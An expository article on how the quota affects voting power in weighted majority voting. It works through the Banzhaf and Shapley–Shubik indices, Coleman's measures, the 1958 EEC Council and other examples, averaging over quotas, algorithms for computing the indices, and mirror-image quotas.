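# How the quota shapes voting power in weighted majority voting

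## Weighted voting and how voting power is measured

In weighted voting, members cast unequal numbers of votes, and a proposal passes once the votes in favour reach a fixed total. At shareholders' meetings, for example, each ordinary share normally carries one vote, so an investor with 4,800 shares casts 4,800 votes. Councils of states often use weighted voting too. In the Council of the European Union, where one minister represents each country, many decisions need the support of 55% of the member states (currently 15 of 27), with at least 65% of the EU's population, as Petróczy and Csató explain in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026). The population test is weighted voting, with each country's population as its votes. The other test gives every country one vote, and a further clause requires any blocking group to contain at least four states.

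A member's *weight* is the number or share of votes it holds. The *quota*, q, is the minimum weight in favour that a proposal needs to pass. Game theorists write such a rule for n members as [q; w₁, w₂, …, wₙ], where w₁ to wₙ are the members' weights. A *coalition* is any set of members, and a *winning coalition* is one whose combined weight reaches the quota. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, dislike the word "coalition" because it suggests an alliance. Here it means only the members who vote yes, whether or not they have coordinated.

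A member's voting power need not be proportional to its number of votes. Oren, Filmus and colleagues (2014), in *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting*, give the example of a parliament where two parties hold 50 seats each and a third holds 20, so a majority of the 120 seats is 61. No party can pass a bill alone, but any two can, because the two large parties have 100 seats together and either of them has 70 with the small party. The small party therefore has as much voting power as each large party.

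The same thing happens in a company whose three owners hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes, an example from Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*. He notes that rewriting the rule as [2; 1, 1, 1] would not change anyone's options. Weights affect power only by helping to determine which coalitions win. The quota also helps determine this, so changing it can redistribute power even if every weight stays the same.

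A member has a *swing* when its vote changes the outcome, given how the others vote. If S is the set of other members voting yes and w(S) is their combined weight, member i has a swing exactly when

w(S) < q ≤ w(S) + wᵢ.

In the parliament above, the small party has a swing whenever one large party votes yes and the other votes no.

A *dummy* is a member who never has a swing. A *veto member* is one without whom no coalition can win, and a *dictator* is a veto member who can win alone. Petróczy and Csató use two voters with weights 2 and 4 to show that changing the quota can change which of these roles a member has. With a quota of 3, the heavier voter is a dictator and the lighter one is a dummy. With a quota of 5, neither can pass anything alone, so both are veto members and have equal power.

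Dummies also occur in real voting bodies. In the European Council of Ministers of 1958, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1, with a quota of 12. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Luxembourg was a dummy until 1972. Its single vote could change the outcome only if the other countries' yes votes totaled exactly 11, which was impossible because their weights were all even.

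### Two ways of counting swings

Voting power here means *a priori* power, the power a member gets from the rule alone, before anything is known about the proposal, the friendships or the diplomatic skill involved. It is meant for comparing rules and will often predict a particular vote badly.

Felsenthal and Machover, in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), trace the history of these measures. Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, introduced a measure of voting power in 1946, but most people working on the subject overlooked it for decades. Shapley and Shubik introduced a different measure, taken from game theory, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented Penrose's basic idea by counting the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the result. Coleman again reached related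 measures in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968; better known in its 1971 version), separating a member's power to initiate action from its power to prevent it.

Penrose and Banzhaf treat every swing alike. Write ηᵢ for the number of swings that member i has. The other n − 1 members can split between yes and no in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so the *Banzhaf measure* is

β′ᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

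This is the probability that member i has a swing when every other member votes by a fair coin flip (an assumption with plenty of critics). The *Banzhaf index* rescales the measures so that they sum to 1:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ).

Penrose started from success, meaning how often the outcome goes the way a member voted. If every member votes by coin flip, this probability is always ½ + ½β′ᵢ, where β′ᵢ is the member's Banzhaf measure. In the 1958 Council, France was on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible divisions, which corresponds to a Banzhaf measure of 5/16. Luxembourg was on the winning side in 32 of the 64, purely by luck, and its measure is 0.

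Many authors use "Banzhaf index" for what is called the Banzhaf measure here, so it is worth checking whether the figures in each paper sum to 1 before comparing two papers.

Shapley and Shubik count orders instead of coalitions. Suppose the members join a coalition one at a time, in random order. At some point one member brings the running total up to the quota, and that member is *pivotal*. The *Shapley–Shubik index* of member i is the share of all n! orders in which i is pivotal:

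φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over all of member i's swings, and s is the number of members already in the coalition when i joins. The factorials count the possible orders of joining, s! for the members before i and (n − s − 1)! for those after. Swings therefore count unequally. In a body of five, for example, a swing counts 1/5 if the member joins first or last, but only 1/30 if it joins third. This matters for extreme quotas, because swings tend to occur in small coalitions when the quota is very low and in large ones when it is very high.

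### A count by hand

In *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games*, Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues use the example of a three-member committee with weights 1, 2 and 3 and a quota of 3.

The members of weight 1 and weight 2 can vote in four ways: neither votes yes, only the member of weight 1 does, only the member of weight 2 does, or both do. The member of weight 3 has a swing in 3 of these 4 cases, all but the last, where the other two already have the 3 votes needed. The members of weight 1 and weight 2 each have a swing in only 1 case out of 4, when the other of the two votes yes and the member of weight 3 votes no.

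There are six orders of joining. Naming the members by their weights:

- 1, 2, 3: member 2 is pivotal
- 2, 1, 3: member 1 is pivotal
- 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1: member 3 is pivotal
- 3, 1, 2 and 3, 2, 1: member 3 is pivotal, having reached the quota alone

| Weight | Share of votes | Swings | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
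| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 2/3 |

The member with 2 votes has no more power than the member with 1 by any of these counts. The heaviest member has half the votes and 60% or 67% of the power, depending on the index.

Coleman's *power to act* describes the committee as a whole. It is the share of all possible coalitions that win. Here it is 5/8, because five of the eight possible coalitions win (the eight include the empty coalition, which loses). Raising the quota never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so it never increases the power to act.

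The two indices are often closer than they are here. For the rule [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], Napel reports that the largest member has 44% of the power by the Banzhaf index and 45% by the Shapley–Shubik index, and that each of the smallest members has 12% or just under. He adds that the two indices never rank a pair of members in opposite orders under any weighted rule. They can still differ greatly in the size of the gap between members, because they are based on different assumptions about how people vote.

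### Coin flips and a shared chance of voting yes

Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, described both counts in terms of how likely a given member is to have a swing when each member has some probability of voting yes on a proposal. The likelihood of a swing depends on how those probabilities of voting yes are chosen.

Under Straffin's *independence* assumption, each member's probability of voting yes is a separate random draw, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A member's chance of a swing is then its Banzhaf measure, because independent draws that average ½ give the same result as everyone flipping a fair coin. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, showed that the probabilities can come from any distributions, including different ones for different members, as long as the draws are independent and average ½. Some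 members may therefore have strong views on most issues while others are always undecided.

Under the *homogeneity* assumption, a single number p is drawn for all voters, again equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each voter votes yes with probability p. One can think of p as how acceptable the proposal is, from almost no one liking it when p is near 0 to almost everyone liking it when p is near 1. A voter's chance of a swing is now the Shapley–Shubik index.

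The committee with weights 1, 2 and 3 makes a good check. Its heaviest member has a swing unless both others vote yes, so the chance of a swing is 1 − p². Setting p = ½ gives 3/4, the Banzhaf measure. Averaging over all values of p gives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, the Shapley–Shubik index. Each of the lighter members needs one particular colleague to vote yes and the other to vote no, which has a chance of p(1 − p). That is 1/4 at p = ½ and 1/6 on average. The same averaging works for any rule, because

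∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ dp = s!(n − s − 1)! / n!,

and the right-hand side is the term in the Shapley–Shubik formula.

In a large body, the choice of model can greatly change the chance that a member has a swing. Suppose 100 members have one vote each and the quota is 80. A member has a swing only if exactly 79 of the other 99 vote yes. If each of them votes by tossing a fair coin, the chance is below one in a billion. With a shared p it is one in a hundred, because some proposals are popular enough to attract about 80 votes. Both figures are correct for the electorate each model assumes.

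### Influence over the outcome, or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two measures grew out of different ideas of what power is. The Banzhaf measure quantifies what they call I-power (for influence), which is how far a member's vote can affect whether a proposal passes. On this view, members vote according to what they think of the proposal, and the result is a public good or a public nuisance that affects everyone, however they voted.

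They call the other kind P-power, for prize. The winners divide a fixed prize among themselves, members vote so as to be among the winners, and a member's power is their expected share of the prize. Shapley and Shubik's index began with this idea. Coleman objected that such prizes are rare. A party convention may give jobs to the delegations that backed the winning candidate, but usually a body is deciding whether to take some action, and the majority can't divide the consequences among its members.

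The distinction between power as influence and power as a share of a prize is less clear than this suggests. Straffin's homogeneity model derives the Shapley–Shubik index as the probability of having a swing, without assuming a prize, so the index can also be read as a measure of influence. Felsenthal and Machover accept the derivation but object that it assumes voters behave alike, which the voting rule alone doesn't justify. They also doubt that the idea of power as a share of a prize is coherent. Napel sees less conflict and treats the indices as different ways of describing the same thing. He suggests that the random orders can also represent how enthusiastic members are about a proposal. The pivotal member is then the least keen of those whose votes the proposal needs, and so the best placed to extract concessions. Petróczy and Csató choose the Shapley–Shubik index for the EU for a practical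 reason: they think one government's support for a bill makes support from the others more likely. That seems a reasonable judgement about the EU, though it would be a poor one for a body whose members decide independently.

Studying the quota gives another reason to use both the Shapley–Shubik index and the Banzhaf measure. The Shapley–Shubik index always sums to 1, so it can show power moving between members but not all members gaining or losing power at once. Suppose three members with one vote each switch from majority rule to unanimity. The Banzhaf measure, which is each member's chance of having a swing, falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/3, as does the Banzhaf index, which also sums to 1.

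Relative and absolute power can move in opposite directions. Under [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the first member has a Banzhaf measure of 1/4 and a Banzhaf index of 1/3. If the fourth member is given a vote, the rule becomes [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], and the first member's measure rises to 3/8 while its index drops to 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover use these two rules to illustrate the error of reading a higher Banzhaf index under a new rule as a gain in power, which is common in the literature and appears in some of their own earlier work. The index can compare members under one rule, but comparing one member's influence at two different quotas requires the Banzhaf measure.

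## How power shifts step by step as the quota moves

A committee of three members with weights 4, 2 and 1 has 7 votes in total, so the quota can be any whole number from 1 to 7. Petróczy and Csató use this committee to illustrate quotas of 3 and above, and it is small enough to do the counting for quotas of 1 and 2 by hand. Each triple below lists the members in the order 4, 2, 1.

| Quota | Winning coalitions that need all their members | Shapley–Shubik index | Swings (out of 4) | Power to act |
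|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {4}, {2}, {1} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 7/8 |
| 2 | {4}, {2} | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 6/8 |
| 3 | {4}, {2, 1} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3, 1, 1 | 5/8 |
| 4 | {4} | 1, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 4/8 |
| 5 | {4, 2}, {4, 1} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3, 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| 6 | {4, 2} | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 2/8 |
| 7 | {4, 2, 1} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/8 |

At a quota of 1, any member can pass a proposal alone, so the weights make no difference. At 2, the 1-vote member can no longer do this, and its support never helps the others because each of them can still pass a proposal alone. At 3, its vote matters again because it and the 2-vote member can together pass a proposal that the 4-vote member opposes. At 4, those two are one vote short, and the 4-vote member is a dictator. At 5, the 4-vote member needs the support of either of the others. At 6 it needs the 2-vote member, and at 7 all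 three must agree.

The power to act falls by 1/8 at every step, while each member's power both rises and falls. The 2-vote member's index rises from 1/3 to 1/2, falls to zero and then rises again. The lightest member is a dummy at every even quota and has the same power as the 2-vote member at every odd quota. Petróczy and Csató swap odd and even in a remark on this example, but their figures agree with the count. The bottom half of the table repeats the top half in reverse because passing a proposal at one quota takes as many votes as blocking it at the mirror-image quota.

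### What one step does

Raising the quota redistributes power only if some winning coalition stops winning. In the 4-2-1 committee that happens at every step, since each whole number from 0 to 7 is the weight of exactly one coalition. Most bodies have gaps between the possible coalition weights, so some increases in the quota change no one's power. Oren and colleagues give the general rule that every member's Shapley–Shubik index stays constant while the quota is above one possible coalition weight and no higher than the next. The same is true of the Banzhaf measure, since both depend only on which coalitions win.

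Suppose that exactly one coalition, P, has weight s, and the quota rises from s to just above it. Before the rise, P wins and every lighter coalition loses, so each member of P has a swing because P would lose without its vote. After the rise, P loses and its members no longer have that swing. Each player outside P gains a swing, because P now loses alone but wins if that player joins.

So power moves from the members of the coalition that has just stopped winning to everyone else. Oren and colleagues prove this for the Shapley–Shubik index when the weights resemble 4, 2, 1. If P has p of the n members, each member of P loses

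(p − 1)!(n − p)! / n!

and each member outside it gains

p!(n − p − 1)! / n!.

For instance, when the 4-2-1 committee raises its quota from 5 to 6, the coalition of the 4-vote and 1-vote members stops winning. Those two members each lose 1/6 of the voting power, and the 2-vote member gains 1/3. If several coalitions have the same weight, their effects add up.

A French example has longer gaps. The Communauté des bords de Vire was a joint public body of three municipalities in Normandy, which existed from 1992 to 2005. Pont-Hébert had 7 seats, La Meauffe 5 and Rampan 3. Béal, Deschamps and colleagues (2021), in *Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games*, list which of the three would have tied at each quota. Counting the orders of joining gives their Shapley–Shubik indices:

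| Quota | Pont-Hébert (7) | La Meauffe (5) | Rampan (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4–5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 9–10 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 11–12 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 13–15 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

French law prescribes a simple majority for such bodies, which here meant 8 of the 15 seats. At that quota any two municipalities could pass a proposal and none could do so alone, so all three had equal power. A quota of 7 or 9 would have given Pont-Hébert two thirds of the power. Unlike in the 4-2-1 committee, no quota makes the largest member a dictator, because La Meauffe and Rampan together outweigh Pont-Hébert. Raising the quota from 10 to 11 would have turned Rampan into a dummy, and raising it from 12 to 13 would have given Rampan a veto.

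In both of these bodies, at least two members have equal power at every quota. Zuckerman and colleagues proved that this always happens with three or more members if each weight exceeds the sum of all the lighter ones, as in 4, 2, 1. Béal and colleagues showed that it also happens in any body of three or four members whose weights all differ. So in a three-member body with three different weights, no quota can make more votes always mean more power.

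In some larger bodies, the quota can be set so that groups with different weights always have different power. The Union Technique de l'Electricité, a French association for electrical standards, gave five groups of members 35%, 27%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the votes. At its majority quota of 51, the groups with 27% and 22% have the same power. Béal and colleagues find that the only whole-number quotas that would give different power to every pair of groups with different weights are those from 39 to 43 and from 58 to 62.

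### Averaged over all quotas, power equals weight

In the 4-2-1 table, the heaviest member's Shapley–Shubik indices add up to

1/3 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4.

The other two columns add up to 2 and 1. Dividing each total by seven, the number of quotas, gives averages of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which equal the members' shares of the votes. The same is true of every weighted voting rule.

To see why, fix an order of joining and lay the members' votes end to end in that order, numbered from 1 to W. In the order 2, 4, 1, the 2-vote member supplies votes 1 and 2, the 4-vote member supplies votes 3 to 6, and the 1-vote member supplies vote 7. The pivotal member at quota q is whoever supplies vote number q. Member i is therefore pivotal at exactly wᵢ of the W possible quotas. Another order moves the member's block of votes along the line but leaves it the same length. Averaging over all orders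 gives

(1/W) × [φᵢ(1) + φᵢ(2) + … + φᵢ(W)] = wᵢ / W,

where φᵢ(q) is member i's Shapley–Shubik index at quota q. If the weights are not whole numbers, the argument still works for a quota drawn uniformly between 0 and W.

The Banzhaf measure follows the same rule. For any set of other members voting yes, member i has a swing at exactly wᵢ quotas, from one vote above that set's total up to that total plus wᵢ. The swings in the 4-2-1 table add up to 16, 8 and 4, again in proportion to the weights. The Banzhaf index does not follow the rule, because it divides by the total number of swings, which changes with the quota. The heaviest member's Banzhaf index averages about 0.552 across the quotas, slightly below its vote share of 0.571.

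It follows that if a member has more power than its share of the votes at one quota, it must have less at some other quota. The lightest member of the 4-2-1 committee has a third of the power at quotas 1 and 7, more than twice its share of the votes, but none at 2, 4 and 6. Lowering the quota therefore doesn't always help light members. This one gains power when the quota drops from 4 to 3 and loses it when the quota drops from 3 to 2.

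A member's power is symmetric about the middle of the quota range, so its average over the upper half alone also equals the member's vote share. (If W is odd, the middle quota gets half weight.) Few bodies would adopt a quota below half, but those that consider only majorities and supermajorities still face the same trade-off.

The averaging rule doesn't limit how far a member's power can differ from its share of the votes at a single quota. None of the seven quotas in the 4-2-1 table gives proportional power. Zick's *On Random Quotas and Proportional Representation in Weighted Voting Games* takes the averaging rule as known and bounds the variance of a member's Shapley–Shubik index when the quota is random, under certain assumptions about how the weights are distributed. If the variance is small, most quotas must give the member power roughly proportional to its votes. Zick concludes that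 proportionality holds at many individual quotas as well as on average, and supports this with calculations for weights drawn independently from binomial distributions.

The weights determine how many quotas give members power roughly proportional to their votes. *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota*, by Zick, Skopalik and Elkind, plots a member's power index against the quota for two bodies of 20 members. In one, the weights range from 1 to 40, and a member with 23 of the 439 votes (5.2%) has close to 5.2% of the power at any quota between roughly 25% and 75% of the total. In the other, all the weights lie between 23 and 36, and the plotted member's index fluctuates strongly, even at quotas near half the total.

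A member's voting power can change abruptly near the ends of the quota's range. For the member with 23 votes, the index is highest at a quota of 23 and lowest at 24. This member can pass a proposal alone at 23 but not at 24, when ten heavier members still can.

Zick and colleagues prove that a member's Shapley–Shubik index reaches its maximum when the quota equals the member's own weight. At that quota, member i is pivotal whenever the members ahead of it in the order have fewer than wᵢ votes between them. This includes every order in which i is pivotal at a lower quota. For a higher quota q, take any order in which i is pivotal. Starting from the front, move members as a block to just behind i, stopping once the block has at least q − wᵢ votes. The members still ahead of i have fewer than wᵢ votes, so i is pivotal at quota wᵢ in the new order. Moving the block back recovers the original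 order, so no two orders turn into the same one. Member i is therefore pivotal in at least as many orders at quota wᵢ as at quota q.

The 4-2-1 table fits the theorem, since the indices of the members with 4, 2 and 1 votes peak at quotas of 4, 2 and 1 respectively. The theorem doesn't hold for the Banzhaf measure. The 2-vote member happens to peak at a quota of 2 by that measure too, but Luxembourg in the Council of 1958 does not peak at a quota equal to its own votes.

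### Luxembourg and the Council of 1958

The Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, in which Luxembourg was a dummy, had 17 votes and a quota of 12. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues) calls the Council "a textbook design failure". The failure resulted from the quota as well as the weights. With a quota of 11 or 13, Luxembourg would have had as much power as Belgium, which had two votes.

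| | Quota 11 | Quota 12 | Quota 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings out of 32: France, Germany, Italy (4 votes each) | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Swings out of 32: Belgium, Netherlands (2 votes each) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Swings out of 32: Luxembourg (1 vote) | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley–Shubik index: France, Germany, Italy | 23.3% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| Shapley–Shubik index: Belgium, Netherlands | 10.0% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
| Shapley–Shubik index: Luxembourg | 10.0% | 0% | 11.7% |
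| Winning coalitions out of 64 | 20 | 14 | 10 |

When the quota rises from 12 to 13, the four coalitions with exactly 12 votes stop winning. One consists of the three large countries, and each of the others combines two large countries with Belgium and the Netherlands. A country loses a swing for each of these coalitions it belongs to and gains one for each it does not. Luxembourg is in none of them, so it gains four swings. Belgium and France are each in three, so Belgium drops from 6 swings to 4 and France from 10 to 8.

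Luxembourg's power depends on whether the quota is even or odd, because all the other countries had even weights. It is a dummy at every even quota, not only at 12. If the quota is odd, a losing coalition of the other countries may be exactly one vote short, and Luxembourg's vote can then make it win.

Parity also explains why Luxembourg ties with Belgium. The votes in favour from the other countries again add up to an even number. At a quota of 13, a losing coalition of these countries is either one vote short, so that either Belgium or Luxembourg could complete it, or at least three short, so that neither could do so alone. So Belgium's second vote gives it no more power than Luxembourg, and the same is true at every odd quota. Over the 17 possible quotas, Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik index must still average 1/17.

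Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik index is highest at a quota of 1, but by the Banzhaf measure it has only 1 swing out of 32 there, compared with 6 out of 32 at a quota of 11.

A quota of 13 would have ended Luxembourg's exclusion, but only 10 of the 64 possible coalitions could then have passed a proposal, compared with 14 at a quota of 12. A quota of 11 looks more attractive, because more coalitions could have won than at 12 and no country would have had fewer swings. By the Shapley–Shubik index, however, Belgium and the Netherlands would each have fallen from 15% to 10%. They would have lost by this only if they cared about their share of the power rather than about influencing decisions. Either quota would also have given Luxembourg about twice the power its share of the votes would suggest.

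The parity effect would have disappeared here if one more country had joined with a single vote. Luxembourg would then have had swings at a quota of 12, for example when two large countries, Belgium and the newcomer voted yes. In other bodies, a member's power can depend on more than whether the quota is odd or even. Zick and colleagues show that with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a member with w votes is a dummy whenever the quota is a multiple of 2w. Any total that falls short of such a quota by w votes or fewer has a 1 in the binary place for w, so only coalitions that already include the member can have that total. The member's power index has a local peak at each quota that is an odd multiple of w.

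### Computing power at every quota

A body with n members has 2ⁿ possible coalitions, about 134 million for the 27 states of the EU. The number of coalitions with each total weight is enough to count the swings, so there is no need to check every coalition.

Let c(s) be the number of coalitions with weight s. Before any members join, the only coalition is the empty one, so c(0) = 1 and every other entry is 0. Then add the members one at a time. When a member with weight w joins, each old coalition stays as it is and also produces a new one that includes the member:

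new c(s) = old c(s) + old c(s − w).

After n rounds the table covers every coalition. To find member i's swings, take that member out again by working upwards from s = 0:

cᵢ(s) = c(s) − cᵢ(s − wᵢ).

Now cᵢ(s) is the number of coalitions of the other members with weight s. Member i has a swing if the others' total is below q by at most wᵢ votes, so its number of swings at quota q is

ηᵢ(q) = cᵢ(q − wᵢ) + … + cᵢ(q − 1),

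counting entries at negative weights as zero. Changing the quota only slides this window along the table. If one keeps running totals of cᵢ, each quota takes a single subtraction.

In the 1958 Council, the table without Belgium has an entry of 1 at each weight from 0 to 3 and from 12 to 15, and an entry of 3 at each weight from 4 to 11. Belgium's window is two entries wide. At a quota of 12, it covers weights 10 and 11, which gives 3 + 3 = 6 swings. At a quota of 13, it covers weights 11 and 12, which gives 3 + 1 = 4. Luxembourg's window is one entry wide, and every second entry in its table is zero.

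Building the table takes about n × W additions, written O(nW) in computer science, and so does finding every member's swings at every quota. W can be very large if the weights are populations, but Petróczy and Csató reduce it to about 45,000 for the EU by dividing each country's population by 10,000 and rounding to whole numbers. Building a table for the EU's population test then takes a little over a million additions.

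The Shapley–Shubik index needs one more piece of information, because a swing counts differently depending on how many members have already joined. The table therefore has to record size as well as weight. Let cᵢ(s, k) be the number of coalitions of k other members with total weight s. Then

φᵢ(q) = Σₖ [k!(n − 1 − k)! / n!] × [cᵢ(q − wᵢ, k) + … + cᵢ(q − 1, k)],

where k runs from 0 to n − 1. The extra dimension multiplies the work by n, so the whole calculation takes O(n²W) steps. It is useful for the EU in any case, since a coalition there also needs a minimum number of states, and the larger table keeps track of that number.

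Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, found a faster method for a single given quota:

| All members, one quota q | Best earlier method | Kakimura and Terai |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | O(nq) | O(n + q log q) |
| Shapley–Shubik | O(n²q) | O(nq log q) |

Their starting point is an older observation that the counts c(s) are the coefficients of the polynomial

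(1 + x^w₁)(1 + x^w₂) … (1 + x^wₙ).

Choosing xʷ from a member's factor (1 + xʷ) corresponds to including that member, so the coefficient of xˢ in the product is the number of coalitions with weight s. Adding members one at a time means multiplying the factors one by one. Kakimura and Terai take logarithms instead, which turns the product into a sum. The series for log(1 + xʷ) has only about q/w terms up to the quota q, and members with equal weights share the same series. Even if every weight from 1 to q occurs, the total number of terms is about q + q/2 + q/3 + … + 1, which grows like q log q. The fast Fourier transform, a standard method for multiplying long polynomials, then helps to turn the sum back into a product in a similar number of steps. Finding the swings takes about q/w more steps for each distinct weight w, which again adds up to about q log q.

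These running times treat every addition or multiplication as one step, however long the numbers are. The counts can have about n binary digits, so accounting for their length multiplies the times by n. The improvement is also smaller for someone who wants power at every quota. With d distinct weights, any method needs at least d × W steps just to write down the results, so the new technique mainly speeds up building the table.

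For weights like 4, 2, 1, where each exceeds the sum of all the lighter ones, Oren and colleagues derive a formula that needs no table. Number the members from heaviest to lightest, find the lightest coalition that reaches the quota, and call its members a₀ < a₁ < … < aᵣ. Write C(m, t) for the number of ways to choose t things from m. A member i outside this coalition has the index

φᵢ = Σ 1 / [aₜ C(aₜ − 1, t)],

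and a member i = aₛ inside it has

φᵢ = 1 / [aₛ C(aₛ − 1, s)] − Σ 1 / [aₜ C(aₜ − 1, t − 1)].

Both sums run over the members of the coalition that are lighter than i. For the 4-2-1 committee at a quota of 5, the lightest winning coalition consists of the 4-vote and 1-vote members, so a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 3. The formula gives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for the 4-vote member and 1/(3 × 2) = 1/6 for each of the others, as in the table. The sizes of the weights matter only for finding the coalition. Weights of 10, 3 and 1 produce the same seven sets of indices in the same order, but make the heaviest member a dictator at every quota from 5 to 10.

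No such shortcut is known for arbitrary weights. Computing either index exactly is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems of its kind, and the table method is fast only when the weights are not enormous. Zuckerman and colleagues show that it can be just as hard to decide which of two quotas gives a member more power. By the theorem of Zick and colleagues, a quota equal to a member's own weight maximises that member's Shapley–Shubik index. But they also prove that deciding whether the current quota is equally good is coNP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast for all weights. For a body with a few thousand votes, the table answers both questions almost instantly.

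## Low and high quotas as mirror images: power to pass and power to block

Suppose four members hold 50, 30, 10 and 10 votes, 100 in all. If the quota is 91, nothing passes unless all four agree. If it is 10, any one of them can pass a proposal alone. The committee would behave very differently under these two rules, yet under both, every member has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/4 and a Banzhaf measure of 1/8.

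This happens with any two quotas that add up to W + 1, as 10 and 91 do here. For the same reason, the table for the 4-2-1 committee reads the same from top to bottom as from bottom to top.

### The mirror rule

To defeat a proposal, the members voting no must leave the yes side short of q. If the weights are whole numbers, the yes side then has at most q − 1 votes, so the no side has at least W + 1 − q. Blocking a proposal at quota q therefore takes exactly as many votes as passing one at quota W + 1 − q. Game theorists call the rule with the same weights and quota W + 1 − q the *dual* of the original rule, and Freixas and Kurz (2013) state it in this form in *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power*.

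The swings carry over as well. Suppose member i has a swing at quota q when a set S of the other members votes yes and the rest, T, vote no. Then

w(S) < q ≤ w(S) + wᵢ.

The weights of S, T and member i add up to W, so subtracting each part from W gives

w(T) ≤ W − q < w(T) + wᵢ.

For whole numbers this is the same as

w(T) < W + 1 − q ≤ w(T) + wᵢ,

which is the condition for member i to have a swing at quota W + 1 − q when T votes yes and S votes no. So exchanging every yes and no turns each swing at one quota into a swing at the other, and exchanging them again turns it back. Each member has the same number of swings at both quotas, and so the same Banzhaf measure and Banzhaf index.

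The Shapley–Shubik index also depends on how many members joined before i. If that number was s, it becomes n − 1 − s after the exchange, and the factor s!(n − 1 − s)!/n! stays the same. The same result follows from reversing the order of joining. For example, the member with 50 votes is pivotal in the order 30, 10, 50, 10 at a quota of 51, and in the reverse order, 10, 50, 10, 30, at a quota of 50.

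The extra 1 in W + 1 − q is needed only because votes come in whole units. For percentages, which can take any value, the mirror image of "at least 65%" is "more than 35%". In the EU Council, for instance, states with more than 35% of the population can together make a proposal fail the population test.

The rule also means that the same procedure can be described in two ways. In a body with 100 votes where nobody abstains, "this passes with 10 votes in favour" is the same rule as "this takes effect unless members with 91 votes object".

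### What the indices leave out

A power index need not give the same figures at both quotas. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, treats self-duality as a separate requirement, under which a member's power should be the same whether it is measured by winning coalitions or by blocking ones. To show that other common requirements don't imply self-duality, Abe constructs an index that sums to 1, gives dummies nothing and treats interchangeable members alike. It equals the Shapley–Shubik index except under the rule that a motion passes if one particular member and at least one other support it, where it gives every member an equal share.

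A quota of 51 produces this rule in the committee with weights 50, 30, 10 and 10. Abe's artificial index gives the largest member 1/4 of the power at a quota of 51 and 3/4 at a quota of 50. Nobody would want to use this index, but it shows that treating the power to pass and the power to block alike is a choice.

Low and high quotas give a member power over different proposals. Suppose each member votes yes with the same probability p, as in Straffin's homogeneity model. At a quota of 10, a member has a swing only if the other three all vote no, which has probability (1 − p)³. At a quota of 91, the other three must all vote yes, which has probability p³. For an unpopular proposal with p = 0.1, the chance of a swing is about 73% at the low quota and 0.1% at the high one. For a popular proposal with p = 0.9, it is 0.1% at the low quota and about 73% at the high one.

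Averaging over all values of p gives 1/4 at both quotas, and setting p = ½ gives 1/8 at both. Both results are correct, but they don't distinguish the power to pass something most members dislike from the power to block something most members want.

### Coleman's two measures

Coleman separated these by asking what a member can do when a proposal would otherwise pass, and what it can do when a proposal would otherwise fail. Leech and Machover (2002), in *Qualified Majority Voting*, give convenient formulas for both. Write ψ for the member's Banzhaf measure (β′ᵢ earlier) and A for the power to act. Then

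power to prevent action = ψ / 2A

power to initiate action = ψ / 2(1 − A).

Since ψ is the member's number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, and A is the number of winning coalitions divided by 2ⁿ, the first formula equals the member's swings divided by the number of winning coalitions. This is the probability that the member could defeat a proposal by switching to no, given that the proposal has enough votes to pass. The second formula divides the same swings by the number of losing coalitions, which gives the probability that the member could make a proposal pass by switching to yes, given that it would otherwise fail.

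At a quota of 10, 15 of the 16 coalitions in the four-member committee win, and each member has one swing. Each member's power to initiate is therefore 1/1 = 1, and its power to prevent is 1/15. At a quota of 91, only one coalition wins, so the two values swap. They swap at any pair of mirror quotas, because a coalition wins at one quota exactly when the members outside it lose at the other. Switching to the mirror quota replaces A with 1 − A in the formulas and leaves ψ unchanged.

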